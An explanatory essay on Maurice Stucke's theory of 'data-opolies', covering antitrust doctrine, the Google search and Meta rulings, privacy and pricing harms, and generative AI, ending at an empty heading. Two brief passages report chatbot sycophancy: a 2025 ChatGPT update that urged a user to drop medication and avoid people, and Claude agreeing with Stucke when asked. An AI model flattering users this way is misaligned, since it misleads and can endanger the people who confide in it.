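# Maurice Stucke on Data-opolies and the Harms They Cause

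## What is a data-opoly, and how does it gain and keep its power?

A data-opoly is a company that controls an important online platform, gathers large amounts of personal data through it, and gains market power from that data. Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee and a former US Justice Department prosecutor, has used the word since at least 2017, mostly for Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta). He argues that such companies can do more harm than earlier monopolies did, even though people pay little or nothing for many of their services.

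### Why a free service looked harmless

US antitrust law, the law against monopolization, cartels and mergers that harm competition, allows a company to be a monopoly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it to become or remain one by improper means. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that a plaintiff must prove that the company holds monopoly power in some market and that it acquired or kept that power by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. A company has monopoly power if it could maximize its profit by charging substantially more than a competitive market would allow. Direct proof of that is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the company has a dominant share of a market that newcomers find hard to enter. The outcome then depends largely on how the judge defines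 the market.

Price became the usual measure in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* that antitrust law should serve only the welfare of consumers, and US courts largely adopted that view. Enforcement declined over roughly the same years. According to the economist Dan Ciuriak (2026), Stucke and his frequent co-author Ariel Ezrachi date the decline from the late 1970s to 2010. Stucke told a Canadian House of Commons hearing on Facebook and the Cambridge Analytica scandal that the US Justice Department brought 39 civil and three criminal cases against monopolies and oligopolies between 1970 and 1972, but had brought only one monopolization case since 2000 (*ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2018).

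Stucke told the committee that people picture a harmful monopoly as a cable company with high prices and poor quality. But Google and Facebook charge their users nothing, and Amazon is known for low prices. Bork saw "no coherent case for monopolization" against Google. Stucke told the interviewer Lynn Parramore, in *Giant Tech Firms Plan to Read Your Mind and Control Your Emotions*, that Bork's argument was that Google cannot be a monopoly because people who do not pay cannot be harmed.

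The defence is flawed even on its own terms because advertisers do pay. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google had raised the price of its text ads in steps, often of 5% to 15%, without considering rivals' prices and largely without losing advertisers. Stucke responds that users also give something up, including their personal data, and he counts eight kinds of harm.

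### Stucke's definition

The idea of a data-opoly began as a rebuttal to the belief that monopolization is less of a worry in a data-driven economy. In *Data-opolies*, a paper that grew out of their 2016 book *Big Data and Competition Policy*, Stucke and Grunes (2017) gave reasons why a company can monopolize a market that runs on data. They also complained that US agencies had not meaningfully prosecuted monopolists for 16 years.

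Stucke (2018) gave the full definition a year later in *Should We Be Concerned About Data-opolies?*, an article in a Georgetown law journal. He defines a data-opoly as a company that controls "a key platform", one that carries "a significant volume and variety of personal data". Acquiring and exploiting that data quickly helps the company obtain significant market power. He compares a key platform to a coral reef because it attracts users, sellers, advertisers, software developers and makers of accessories, much as a reef attracts fish. Apple's and Google's key platforms are their mobile operating systems, Amazon's is the largest online marketplace, and Facebook's is the largest social network.

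In the same article, Stucke also claimed that data-opolies can last longer than some earlier monopolies and can more easily escape antitrust scrutiny. He returned to the first claim in *The Rise of the Data-opolies*, the opening chapter of his book *Breaking Away*. There, Stucke (2022) points out that the average half-life of a publicly traded US company is about ten and a half years, and asks why these four companies have dominated several markets for much longer. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke (2026) also counted Microsoft among the data-opolies.

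In Stucke's account, an ordinary monopolist sells a worse car or more expensive steel, whereas a data-opoly is unlikely to raise prices for consumers. He fears that a data-opoly will damage privacy, personal autonomy and politics. It can also use its own data to see which new products are gaining users, an ability he calls a "nowcasting radar".

Holding a lot of data does not by itself make a company a data-opoly. *The New York Times* knows a good deal about what its readers do while they read an article, Stucke told Parramore, but without outside trackers it knows little about which site they visit next or what video they watch. The owner of a platform where people spend much of their day does not have that problem. Data brokers, firms that trade in data about people, don't qualify on that basis alone either, because they typically have no platform that people use and so depend on others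 to collect the data. California's 2020 privacy law lets people opt out of advertising that follows them from site to site. Stucke says this may further favor the largest companies, because smaller publishers rely on that kind of tracking and on brokers, while Facebook can go on using much of what it collects on its own network.

### How data brings in more data

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Some network effects don't depend on data. For example, a parent who wants photos of the school play goes to Facebook because the other parents are there. In a data-driven network effect, more users generate more data, which improves the product. Google search is the best-documented case, because it went to trial. Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and in his 2025 opinion on remedies he described the cycle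 in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. Google records which results people click on, and uses the record to decide which pages to crawl, how often to revisit them and how to rank them.
2. Better results attract more users, and the same records help Google to choose ads that people will click on.
3. More users and better-aimed ads attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring more revenue. Google took in nearly $47 billion from advertising in 2014 and over $146 billion in 2021.
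5. Google spends some of the revenue on improving search and some on payments to companies such as Apple, which make Google the default search engine on their devices. The defaults bring in more searches, and with them more data.

Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its core ranking models uses 13 months of click-and-query data, which Microsoft would need 17.5 years to gather through its own search engine, Bing. An expert witness also examined 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google, Bing or both over seven days. Of these, 93% were entered only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

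The 93% figure counts distinct phrases, most of them presumably rare. A company with nine times the queries would see far more rare phrases than its rival even if they were of no use to it, so the figure alone doesn't show that they help Google. The judge thought they do help, because rare searches make up about a third of all queries by volume. Bing struggles with these searches, as it does with those about a particular place or a recent event, partly because it sees each one so seldom. People who get poor answers leave, so a small search engine has even less data with which to improve.

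Judge Mehta thought data explained only part of Google's success. He also credited Google's engineers with building the best search engine in the industry, and noted that Microsoft had been late to mobile phones. He treated the network effects as a feature of the market rather than a result of Google's unlawful contracts. But the contracts steered about half of all US queries to Google, which ensured that it got most of the benefit from those effects.

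Economists have also questioned how much the extra data is worth. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to estimate how its results improve as it gathers more data. They found positive but diminishing returns. With all of Google's data, they predict, the share of searches on which a Bing user clicks a result would go from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it needs strong assumptions. (Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.)

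Their field experiment with 2,354 internet users pointed to a different source of Google's strength, which is that many people seem to stay with it because they have never tried anything else. Among Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep using Bing afterwards, and most of those said it was better than they had expected.

The study covers only desktop search, where Judge Mehta had already found that Bing's quality is comparable to Google's, so there was perhaps little for extra data to improve. On phones, Google's lead in data is about twice as large. Still, if Bing can match Google on the desktop with such a small fraction of its data, the loop cannot be as decisive there as the 17.5-year figure suggests. The court's findings are good evidence that the loop exists, but weaker evidence of how much of Google's power comes from it rather than from default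 settings and habit.

### If anyone can copy data, how can it confer power?

Data is non-rivalrous, meaning one party can use it without leaving less for anyone else. If Facebook knows a person's birthday, a rival can know it too. On this view, data is a poor basis for a monopoly because no company can corner the supply.

Stucke accepts the premise. His reply is that a company can still keep data to itself, and that non-rivalry makes such hoarding more wasteful, since sharing would cost the holder none of the data. He told Parramore that the companies with the largest data sets give researchers access selectively, for purposes the companies approve of, which divides the world into data "haves" and "have nots". (He does not conclude that everyone should get everything. Stalkers can extract value from location data as well.)

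The other half of the answer is the speed at which data arrives, which is why his definition includes velocity. Much of a platform's useful data goes out of date, though some, such as a birthday, does not. In an example from a Google document in the search case, someone who searches for "us open" in June probably wants golf, while someone who searches for it in September probably wants tennis. A rival with a perfect copy of Google's records from last winter would have no data on this week's news. It would need the continuing flow of data that comes from having the users. The point is weaker for rare searches on settled subjects, where an old copy would serve a rival well for some time.

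I think the usual form of the objection fails because it confuses data that could in principle be shared with data that rivals can actually get. The better objection is that data has diminishing returns. A company can have exclusive control of a huge store of data and gain little from the last nine-tenths of it, and Stucke's point about hoarding does not address that.

### Meta, TikTok and the meaning of monopoly

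In November 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook and one of Stucke's examples of a data-opoly, won an antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had sued at the end of 2020, alleging that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe in that market. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge Boasberg found that Meta holds no monopoly now, so he did not decide whether the purchases were anticompetitive.

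The judge based his decision on how people use the apps. Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, and 7% of their time on Instagram. Much of the rest now goes to short videos by strangers, selected by an algorithm. TikTok and YouTube offer nearly the same thing. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025, and Meta copied its format to keep people from leaving. The judge therefore put all four apps in one market, where Meta's share is too small for a monopoly. The law firm Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* quotes his conclusion that "including TikTok alone defeats the FTC's case", so the result did not depend on YouTube.

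Timing mattered as much as how the market was defined. The FTC sued under a statute that lets it seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the judge read the present tense strictly. He accepted that social-networking apps may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020, as Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* notes, but that was not enough for the FTC to win.

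The FTC appealed in January 2026, insisting that the trial evidence showed Meta had held a monopoly for more than a decade. Its officials said the judge had got the market analysis wrong, though observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*). By May the agency was also arguing that the court should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In a brief of 27 August, the Washington Legal Foundation urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026). The appeal was then still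 pending.

The complaint about timing has some force, because this suit took almost five years to reach judgment and a company in such a fast-changing market could lose its monopoly in that time. Judge Boasberg conceded that a law reaching past violations with lingering effects "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but Congress had not passed one.

Stucke still listed Meta among the data-opolies in 2026, after the ruling, which is consistent with his definition. That definition requires a key platform, a large flow of personal data and significant market power, which is a matter of degree, while Section 2 requires monopoly power in a market that the plaintiff must define and defend. Facebook has more than 3 billion monthly users, and Meta tracks how each of them responds to ads and adjusts how many it shows them. A company can have that reach and data and still compete hard with TikTok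 for people's time.

A firm can be a data-opoly without being a monopolist in law, but the label then proves less. TikTok's growth challenges the claim that data makes these companies durable, because it built a vast American audience in a few years against Meta, which had far more data on Americans' social lives. Stucke can answer that Meta kept its revenue intact and that TikTok's arrival did not improve anyone's privacy. Neither answer would win a case under Section 2. A government would have to use some other law against a data-opoly that is not a monopolist.

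## How can a free service harm the people who use it?

Stucke gave his fullest public list of harms on 4 October 2018, to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was studying Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. In the transcript, *Evidence* (2018), he names eight: degraded quality, surveillance, a transfer of wealth from consumers to data-opolies, loss of trust, costs to third parties, less innovation, social and moral concerns such as addiction and lost autonomy, and political concerns. Five of these fall mostly on users, while third-party costs, lost innovation and political power also affect many people who don't use the services.

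### Privacy as part of quality

A company can compete on privacy as it competes on price or speed. If two search engines give equally good results, the one that stores less about its users is the better product. A monopolist with no such rival can collect more data than it could in a competitive market, and Stucke told the committee that this "can be the equivalent of charging an excessive price".

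Stucke doesn't expect privacy policies to restrain a data-opoly, because reading one does little good when the only alternative is to go without the service. He also cited surveys by Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania, who found that people assume a company with a privacy policy protects their privacy, whatever the policy says.

Stucke's best evidence that rivals protect privacy is Facebook's history. He told Parramore that while MySpace was a serious competitor, Facebook could not risk being as "rapacious" with data as it later became. But this is only one company, and smartphones and advertising technology were also changing during that period, so the loss of a rival can't explain all of the difference.

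"Too much data" also implies that there is a right amount, and nobody has a good way to find it. The American Antitrust Institute (2021) argued that working markets for privacy are largely missing because people lack clear rights over their data and know far less than companies do about how it is used. Without such a market, an enforcer has no competitive benchmark to compare Facebook with. Competition authorities usually ask whether a company could profitably raise its price by a small but significant amount. Stucke suggested asking the same about a small but significant cut in privacy, but he did not say how to measure the cut.

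Privacy may be too varied for any single measure. Douglas (2024), in *What is Privacy—to Antitrust Law*, criticizes antitrust lawyers for treating it as one quality that rises and falls with competition, while privacy scholars trace it to control, solitude, confidentiality, autonomy, dignity and more. Suppose a browser blocks other companies' trackers but keeps a full history of its own. Its users gain privacy in one sense and lose it in another, and a judge can't tell from the single-quality view how to weigh the two. Douglas thinks this view leads courts and legislators to put competition ahead of privacy without examining the choice. Dominant companies can also use it in their defense, as Apple did when it persuaded a US appeals court that it had kept competitors out of its app store in order to compete on privacy. Bamberger and Corren (2026), in *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, go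 further and argue that competition law operates as "an anti-privacy framework".

Douglas's objection is serious for an enforcer who must prove a case with a single measure of privacy, but it does less to weaken the claim that users lose something. A company that starts recording people's movements and gives them nothing in return has made them worse off on almost any account of privacy. Stucke's list also divides privacy among several entries, including separate ones for surveillance and autonomy.

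### Surveillance and lost trust

When a few companies hold most of the data, a government has fewer companies to pressure for it. Stucke told the committee he had heard concerns in Hong Kong that companies were supplying data for a general score of each citizen in return for favors. A government that can't get the data openly can try to get it covertly, and a very large store of data also attracts hackers. Stucke grants that a data-opoly has more reason than a small company to guard its data. Dividing the same records among fifty poorly defended companies might not make anyone safer.

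In one of his examples, however, the government did not have to capture a data-opoly, because smaller sellers were willing to supply the data. The US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to obtain people's location data. Stucke told Parramore that the first Trump administration then bought location data from commercial databases and used it to find people who were in the country illegally.

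Stucke returns most often to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. As he recounts in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Let a Few Tech Companies Monopolize Our Data*, the firm wanted to predict voters' personalities so that it could appeal to their hopes and fears. It got the data to train its algorithm from a Cambridge University professor, whose app collected information on 50 million people, counting both Facebook users and their friends. By June 2018 the estimate had grown to as many as 87 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's time to rein in the data barons* (2018). Stucke presented the case to the committee as an example of covert surveillance. But Facebook allowed app developers to collect such data at the time, so the case is better evidence of how loosely a company may treat data when it doesn't expect its users to leave.

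Loss of trust harms people who stay away from a product. Someone who would benefit from a health-tracking watch but refuses to buy one because of where the data might go loses that benefit, and the maker loses a sale. Economists call this a deadweight loss, because nobody gains what the two of them give up. Stucke gave the committee no estimate of its size. This harm is also in slight tension with his claim that users stayed with Facebook after the scandal, though they can both be true if people avoid products they can do without but stay on the network where their friends are.

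### Four ways to take wealth without charging a price

Stucke told the committee that a data-opoly can extract wealth in four ways. It can pay less than fair value for people's data. It can get users' creative work, such as YouTube videos and Facebook posts, for free. It can copy material from photographers, authors, musicians and newspapers onto its own site, which harms suppliers rather than users. Finally, it can use what he calls behavioral discrimination to get people to buy things they would not otherwise want, at the highest price they will pay.

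The first channel is hard to assess because nobody knows the fair value of personal data. When a committee member asked how to value it, Stucke answered that it often has no market price. He told Parramore that pricing each piece of data is like valuing a painting by Georges Seurat dot by dot, since only the company that holds all the dots can see the picture. This is a good reason to doubt that users strike an informed bargain. But it also means that Stucke can't say how large the transfer is, or even that users lose on balance, given the free maps, search and video they receive.

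Behavioral discrimination is easier to describe precisely. In a made-up example, an item costs $3 to supply, and three buyers value it at $10, $7 and $4. If the seller must charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $7. Two people buy, and the profit is $8. A price of $10 would bring one sale and a $7 profit, and a price of $4 would bring three sales and a $3 profit. At $7, the first buyer gets something they value at $10 for $3 less, and the third buys nothing.

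If the seller knows what each buyer would pay, it can charge $10, $7 and $4. Its profit rises to $12, all three get the item, and no buyer gains anything from the purchase. If the seller also learns when the third buyer feels low, it can show an ad at that moment that raises the buyer's valuation to $6. The seller then charges $6 and its profit rises to $14, but once the mood passes, the buyer has paid $6 for something they value at $4.

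| | Prices paid | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | $7, $7 | $8 | $3 |
| Personal prices | $10, $7, $4 | $12 | $0 |
| Personal prices and manipulation | $10, $7, $6 | $14 | −$2 |

The manipulation here moves $2 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. It would do more harm with a fourth buyer who values the item at only $2. An ad that raised that buyer's valuation to $5 would earn the seller $2 but cost the buyer $3, a net loss, because the item costs more to make than it is worth to that buyer.

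Personal prices can also help people with less money. The third buyer gets the item only because the seller can charge less than $7. Real sellers guess imperfectly what each buyer will pay. If this one charged the third buyer $3.50 and the others $7, its profit would be $8.50, the third buyer would gain 50 cents and nobody would lose. *Personalized Pricing* (2025), an overview from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, lists this kind of market expansion as a possible benefit.

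In economic theory, a firm's use of personal data can help or harm consumers, depending on what the firm does with it. Bonatti's *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* (2023) models a consumer of type θ whose benefit is (θ + λa)², where a is an action that the firm matches to its best estimate of θ. When the firm knows more about consumers, they gain on average if λ is positive, which makes the action like a quality improvement, but lose if λ is negative, which makes it like a price. The second result covers the textbook monopolist who sets personal prices, but it assumes that everyone buys with or without them, so it leaves out poorer buyers who could afford the item only at a personal price.

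This defense covers prices based on what people actually want. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that what people will pay reflects their misperceptions as well as their preferences, so whether price discrimination is harmful depends on which of the two the seller targets. Stucke's fourth channel is most harmful when the seller exploits or creates misperceptions.

### How common are personal prices?

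The evidence on personalized pricing is thin, partly because people use one name for several practices. Speakers at a discussion published by The Capitol Forum distinguished a personalized price, which is meant to match the most that one person will pay, from a group price and from a dynamic price, which changes with the time of day or with demand. An airfare that rises as the plane fills is dynamic, and everyone who checks it at the same moment may see the same fare.

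In 2023 Bonatti was still asking why there was little or no personalized pricing. The FTC opened a formal study of what it calls "surveillance pricing" in July 2024 and ordered several firms to explain how they use consumer data to target prices, according to *Personalized Pricing*. Researchers have recorded personalized offers and varying prices in online shopping, hotels and ticketing, but economists writing in 2026 still rely on observations from 2014. This evidence does not establish that data-opolies routinely charge each person a different price.

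But personalized ads and search results are common, and they can steer people toward more expensive products without changing any price. In the illustration, a seller who charges everyone $7 and persuades the third buyer that the item is worth $7 also makes $12, and an investigator would find no personalized prices. So the rarity of personalized pricing weakens only the part of Stucke's claim about behavioral discrimination that concerns prices. The other part depends on whether companies can change what people want.

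### Why hold the attention of people who can't leave?

Facebook profits from making its product compulsive even if its users have nowhere else to go, because each extra hour they spend lets it show more ads and collect more data, which helps it target later ads. A cable monopolist, by contrast, collects the same monthly fee whether a subscriber watches one hour a day or six, so once it has a subscriber, it has little reason to make its programs hard to turn off. Advertising brought in 97.6% of Meta's revenue in 2024, as Stucke (2025) notes in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*.

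Stucke distinguishes between using data to predict behavior and using it to change behavior. When a teenager leaving for college needs a laptop, Facebook saves her time by showing her some that suit her. He doesn't object to that kind of prediction. To change her behavior, the company shows her images that make her feel inferior, because they keep her looking, and then sells advertisers access to her while she feels that way. He told Parramore that gambling apps do something similar when they identify people prone to addiction and entice them back, even when they are in financial difficulty. So a company can do this without being a data-opoly.

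Stucke has some evidence that platforms can influence feelings. In Facebook's "emotional contagion" study, the company showed some users more positive news and others more negative news, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. The study doesn't show that the company can get people to buy a particular product. His evidence that platforms sell users' emotional states to advertisers comes from a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, who wrote that the company let advertisers reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Her account is specific and disturbing, but it doesn't measure how much the targeting changed what teenagers bought.

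### What generative AI adds

In his 2025 paper, Stucke argues that generative AI will make profiles more intimate and manipulation cheaper. He describes a loop in which a company aims an ad at someone, watches the response, trains its model on the new data, refines the profile, and holds the person's attention for the next ad. Machine learning already ran much of this loop, but generative AI can also write the ad and produce its images, so the message can vary from person to person. Stucke expects that the message will eventually change while the person is watching.

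The data going into the loop is also growing. Zeta, a little-known marketing company, holds an average of more than 2,500 attributes per person on over 245 million people in the United States. AI models can infer sensitive facts from details that seem harmless, including about people who never signed up, because friends upload their contact lists and advertisers upload their customer records. Some researchers have trained a model to recognize emotions from videos of people's faces as they watched ads, with around 90% accuracy. The model only recognizes emotions, so a company would still have to know which ad to show someone who is sad.

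Meta has told investors that AI-driven recommendations raised time spent on Facebook by 8% in 2024 and on Instagram by 6%. It also estimated that businesses using its AI image tool saw 7% more conversions, meaning purchases or other actions an advertiser wants. Stucke reads these figures as signs of more effective manipulation. They might be, but conversions would also rise if Meta got better at showing laptops to people who need laptops. Stucke's distinction between predicting behavior and changing it is important, but we can't tell from either figure which one Meta is doing. To find out, researchers would have to run an experiment that includes asking people after a purchase whether they were glad they made it.

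Chatbots may give companies a more direct way to influence people, since users confide in them. In *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Stucke describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The chatbot encouraged one user to give up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and to have "minimal interaction" with people. OpenAI called the model's sycophancy a "blind spot".

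ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising revenue can't have been the direct cause. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by March it planned to show them to all free and low-cost users in the United States, as Snyder reports in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). OpenAI now has the incentive that worries Stucke, and many people tell ChatGPT their troubles. The incentive is not yet universal, since some of OpenAI's largest competitors market themselves as ad-free.

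### "Show me some actual harms"

Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, the first legislator to question Stucke in 2018, said Stucke had talked a lot about potential harms and asked him for actual ones. Truth on the Market's *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* (2021) likewise criticized antitrust scholars for alleging "a vast array of potential harms" from Big Tech in the manner of dystopian fiction.

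Stucke began with privacy. He said people of all ages want more of it but are resigned to not getting it because they feel powerless. After the Cambridge Analytica story broke, he noted, a movement formed to delete Facebook, yet the company's next quarterly results showed no damage to its revenue or user numbers. He argued that in a competitive market, some company would have offered those angry users the privacy they wanted. He also cited a European case about Google's treatment of rival shopping sites and said he could give evidence for all eight harms from his Georgetown article, but Erskine-Smith had four minutes left and moved on to solutions.

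The Facebook evidence is weaker than it sounds. The story broke in mid-March 2018 and the quarter ended on 31 March, so those first results covered only about two weeks of any reaction. More importantly, users who stay may be trapped or may not care very much, and revenue and user numbers look the same in both cases. Stucke needs the surveys on resignation to tell the two apart, and even the surveys record what people say they want rather than what they would give up to get it.

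Two committee members presented the case that people need not worry about trading their data for free services. Erskine-Smith mentioned a café that gives students free coffee in return for details of their studies, which mean little to each student but are useful to the company in bulk. Mr. Picard said that access to software worth billions was "a fair deal for a few names and numbers". Stucke replied that Facebook was collecting far more than people chose to post. It could track them on other websites through "Like" buttons, and German officials investigating the practice thought users were unaware of it. He also said that a true market price for the data would require rival bidders.

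Bonatti's model gives Stucke a better answer, because it shows how people can willingly accept a deal and still lose by it. Suppose someone would gain $10 from using a platform anonymously but only $6 if it shares their data with sellers. If the platform offers only the version that shares data, the person still joins and gains $6, but that is $4 less than they would gain with anonymity. The legislators compared the service with no service, while Stucke compares it with the same service on better terms. His comparison is the right one for judging market power, provided a company could afford to offer those terms.

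Even a real choice may not protect people, since one person's data can reveal a lot about others. If a platform can already predict someone's tastes from millions of similar users, that person gains little privacy by refusing to share their data, and may as well sell it for little. Everyone else faces the same choice, and Bonatti shows that under some conditions a platform can then collect vast amounts of data for very little, even if each user fully controls their own data and all would be better off if everyone refused. The friends of people who installed the Cambridge Analytica professor's app were in a worse position, because nobody had asked for their consent.

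## What do data-opolies do to rivals, innovation and public debate?

Data-opolies can also harm people who never use their services, because many other companies need their platforms to reach customers. A phone with no apps attracts few buyers, so the owner of a phone platform wants app makers to do well. Once the owner sells a competing product, it also has a reason to hold them back. Stucke calls a company in this position a "frenemy".

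### Suppliers that are also competitors

Stucke used Uber as an example in his testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. When he and Ezrachi were writing *Virtual Competition*, Uber was worried about local taxi commissions. They thought its bigger problem was that it could reach riders only through phones running Apple's or Google's software. A phone platform that moved into maps and self-driving cars would eventually compete with Uber while controlling what Stucke called Uber's "oxygen supply".

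Stucke said a platform could degrade a competitor's app or remove it. Google removed Disconnect, an app that reduced tracking, from its Android app store. Someone who heard Stucke present his research said that accepting such an app was like inviting an arsonist into one's home. The removal doesn't prove that Google meant to protect its tracking business, since a store might bar any app that interferes with other apps, whoever makes them. But Google earns its money from tracking and was deciding whether people could install a tool that reduced it, and Disconnect had only one other large phone platform to turn to.

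The Google Shopping case is better evidence, because the European Commission investigated it and issued a decision in 2017, which the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. Stucke told the committee that Google recognized its price-comparison service was subpar but put it on the first page of search results and left competing services on the fourth page or later. Few people look past the first page, so Google could take away most of a competitor's visitors through ranking alone.

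### Acquire, copy, or kill

A data-opoly's nowcasting radar lets it notice a new competitor while that competitor is still small, whereas a steelmaker with a monopoly might not notice one until it started losing orders. Stucke's main example is Onavo, a Facebook app that promised to protect its users' privacy. He told Parramore that one executive called the app "the gift that kept on giving" because its data showed that WhatsApp was turning from a messaging service into a possible competitor to Facebook. Facebook then bought WhatsApp.

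Stucke thinks all the data-opolies respond to threats from newcomers in the same way, which he calls "Acquire, Copy, or Kill". The company first tries to buy the newcomer. If the owners refuse, it copies the product. Earlier monopolies could copy products too, but a data-opoly can offer its copy to users it already has, which keeps the newcomer from reaching the size it needs to survive. It can also try to kill the newcomer's product by making it work badly on the platform or removing it.

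Spotting a threat early helps a data-opoly only if it then makes a product that people prefer or can persuade the newcomer to sell. Meta copied TikTok's format, but TikTok kept growing. Google missed an even larger opportunity in its own laboratories. Its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a competing product, as Barnett (2026) points out in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*.

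### Which innovations get through

Stucke criticizes data-opolies for the kind of innovation that reaches the public, not for innovating too little. They spend heavily on research, and some of it disrupts other industries. But in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi argue that these companies promote "sustaining" innovation, which supports their existing business, and suppress innovation that threatens it.

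Data-opolies can hold back innovation even when there are plenty of inventors. In *Digitalisation and its impact on innovation*, a paper for the European Commission, Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) distinguish the supply of new technology from people's willingness to adopt it. Several important technologies took decades to spread, but a dominant platform can shorten adoption to years or even months by putting a new product in front of its users. It can also slow adoption by making a product hard to find or by setting its own product as the default. Their example is ad blocking on smartphones, which they say Google and Apple held back for years.

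It is hard to measure innovation that never happened. With ad blocking, it's clear what phone users were missing because people already had it on their desktop computers. Most suppressed products have no such comparison, and total research spending doesn't help because it also includes spending on better methods of tracking and manipulation. A government also can't assume that more competition means more innovation. Ezrachi and Stucke cite work by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, who found an inverted U, in which innovation rises as competition increases from a low level, then falls when competition becomes intense.

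### Did generative AI prove Stucke wrong?

If hoarded data keeps newcomers out of any market, it should have kept them out of AI, where companies train models on enormous amounts of data. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, observed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple had vast stores of data and long experience with AI, but startups such as OpenAI and Midjourney had taken the lead. They concluded that an incumbent's advantage in data is much smaller than regulators assume. They also objected to calling data a barrier to entry at all. They argued that a company using data to improve its product is competing, and that every improvement to a product makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

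Abbott and Marar made a similar argument in the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*. They noted that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than OpenAI's GPT-4, and most of the popular models had been trained entirely on public web data. Developers can also license data or buy it from brokers. The kind of data often matters more than the amount. A face-recognition system for a large American city will do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race. And unlike with a social network, people don't choose a chatbot because their friends use it.

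Barnett adds that the large platforms have helped newcomers enter the market. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which might otherwise still be a little-known startup. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud computing in October 2025. Two months later, ChatGPT had about 75% of the US chatbot market, while Google's Gemini had almost 6%.

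In his Fordham essay, Stucke replies that a chatbot needs more than training data. A model learns from material collected up to a certain date, and retraining it to include this week's news would be slow and expensive. Developers instead use grounding, in which the chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, sends them to a search engine, and writes its answer from the pages that come back. Although anyone can collect old web pages, a chatbot needs a good search engine to find current ones, and Google has far more data than anyone else for improving its search engine.

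Stucke describes four ways in which Google could exploit this lead.

- It could give Gemini better search results than it gives competing models.
- It could degrade the results it supplies to competitors, or limit how many queries they may send.
- It could charge them more.
- It could refuse to supply them.

Stucke has evidence that Google has refused a rival access, because OpenAI once asked it for a grounding partnership and Google declined. He also has some evidence that Google favors its own model. Gemini uses an internal Google system called FastSearch, while outside customers get information drawn from its results but not the ranked results themselves. Degraded results and higher fees for rivals remain possibilities. Google limits customers to a million grounded queries a day, but a general limit doesn't prove that it wants to weaken a particular competitor.

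The critics and Stucke are partly arguing about different data. The critics have a strong case about training data. But Stucke's reply depends on Google's "monopoly over search indexing", a phrase that even the Mercatus Center paper uses.

### A trial of three chatbots

In October 2025, Stucke asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess a blog post that summarized his essay. The post mentioned the previous month's assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk. ChatGPT and Claude marked this as a serious error and treated Kirk as still alive. Only Gemini got it right. Stucke attributes the difference to Google's search index.

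This anecdote covers one news event and doesn't show what caused the chatbots' mistake. Kirk's death was front-page news, so any working search engine would have found it. ChatGPT and Claude probably answered without searching. That is a defect, but a company can fix it without Google's help by making its chatbot search more often. Stucke also quotes Claude's later statement that the mistake supported his argument, but he had asked Claude whether it did, and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

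A better test would ask each chatbot, with search turned on, several hundred questions about recent events, including obscure local stories as well as famous ones. If Google's index matters as much as Stucke thinks, Gemini's lead should be largest on the obscure stories.

### Who leads, and who pays?

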